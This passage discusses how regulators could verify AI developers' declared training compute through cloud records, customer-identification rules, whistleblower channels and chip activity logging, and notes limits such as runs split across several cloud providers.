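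Two governments that agreed to limit training would have the same difficulty checking on each other. The 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China produced no published limit on training compute. If the two countries agreed on one, the United States would have to start from an estimate of China's chip stock that smuggling makes uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

### Cloud records and whistleblowers

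Cloud companies keep records for billing and to monitor performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use these records to check a declared training run against data that the developer didn't supply, and to identify customers that had rented enough chips for an undeclared run.

For the second purpose, they suggest rules like those that make banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would have to identify anyone who rented more than a set amount of computing power, and perhaps find out who owned the customer and what the chips were for. Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of this rule for foreign customers. Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters and require chip sellers to disclose large sales.

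A developer could evade these checks by dividing a run among several cloud companies. If four companies each supplied 2 million of the 8 million H100-hours, none of their records would show a run above the European threshold. A regulator could add up the four sets of records, but only if it had them all, so the reporting limit for cloud companies would need to be well below the compute of the runs it is meant to catch. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

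The legal obstacles are harder to overcome than the technical ones. Even if the AI Act gives regulators the right to see cloud records, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments, especially the United States. Cloud companies may refuse to share information they have promised to keep confidential. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that very intrusive checks could seem heavy-handed.

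They therefore consider a voluntary scheme in which developers would ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer support its figure, but a developer hiding a run would not ask for the records.

Employees may know things that a chip count can't show, such as the purpose of a job. Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for staff at both developers and cloud companies. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower law, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. If a developer trains an undeclared model on its own chips, no cloud company has independent records. An employee's report may then be the only practical evidence, but a regulator can't count on receiving one.

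The most ambitious proposal that Erben and colleagues discuss is for chips to log their own activity. Inspectors would read the logs regularly, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that none escaped inspection. This would come close to metering training compute, and could expose under-reported and undeclared runs. But the technology wasn't available when they wrote in 2025, and a complete system would need the cooperation of governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.
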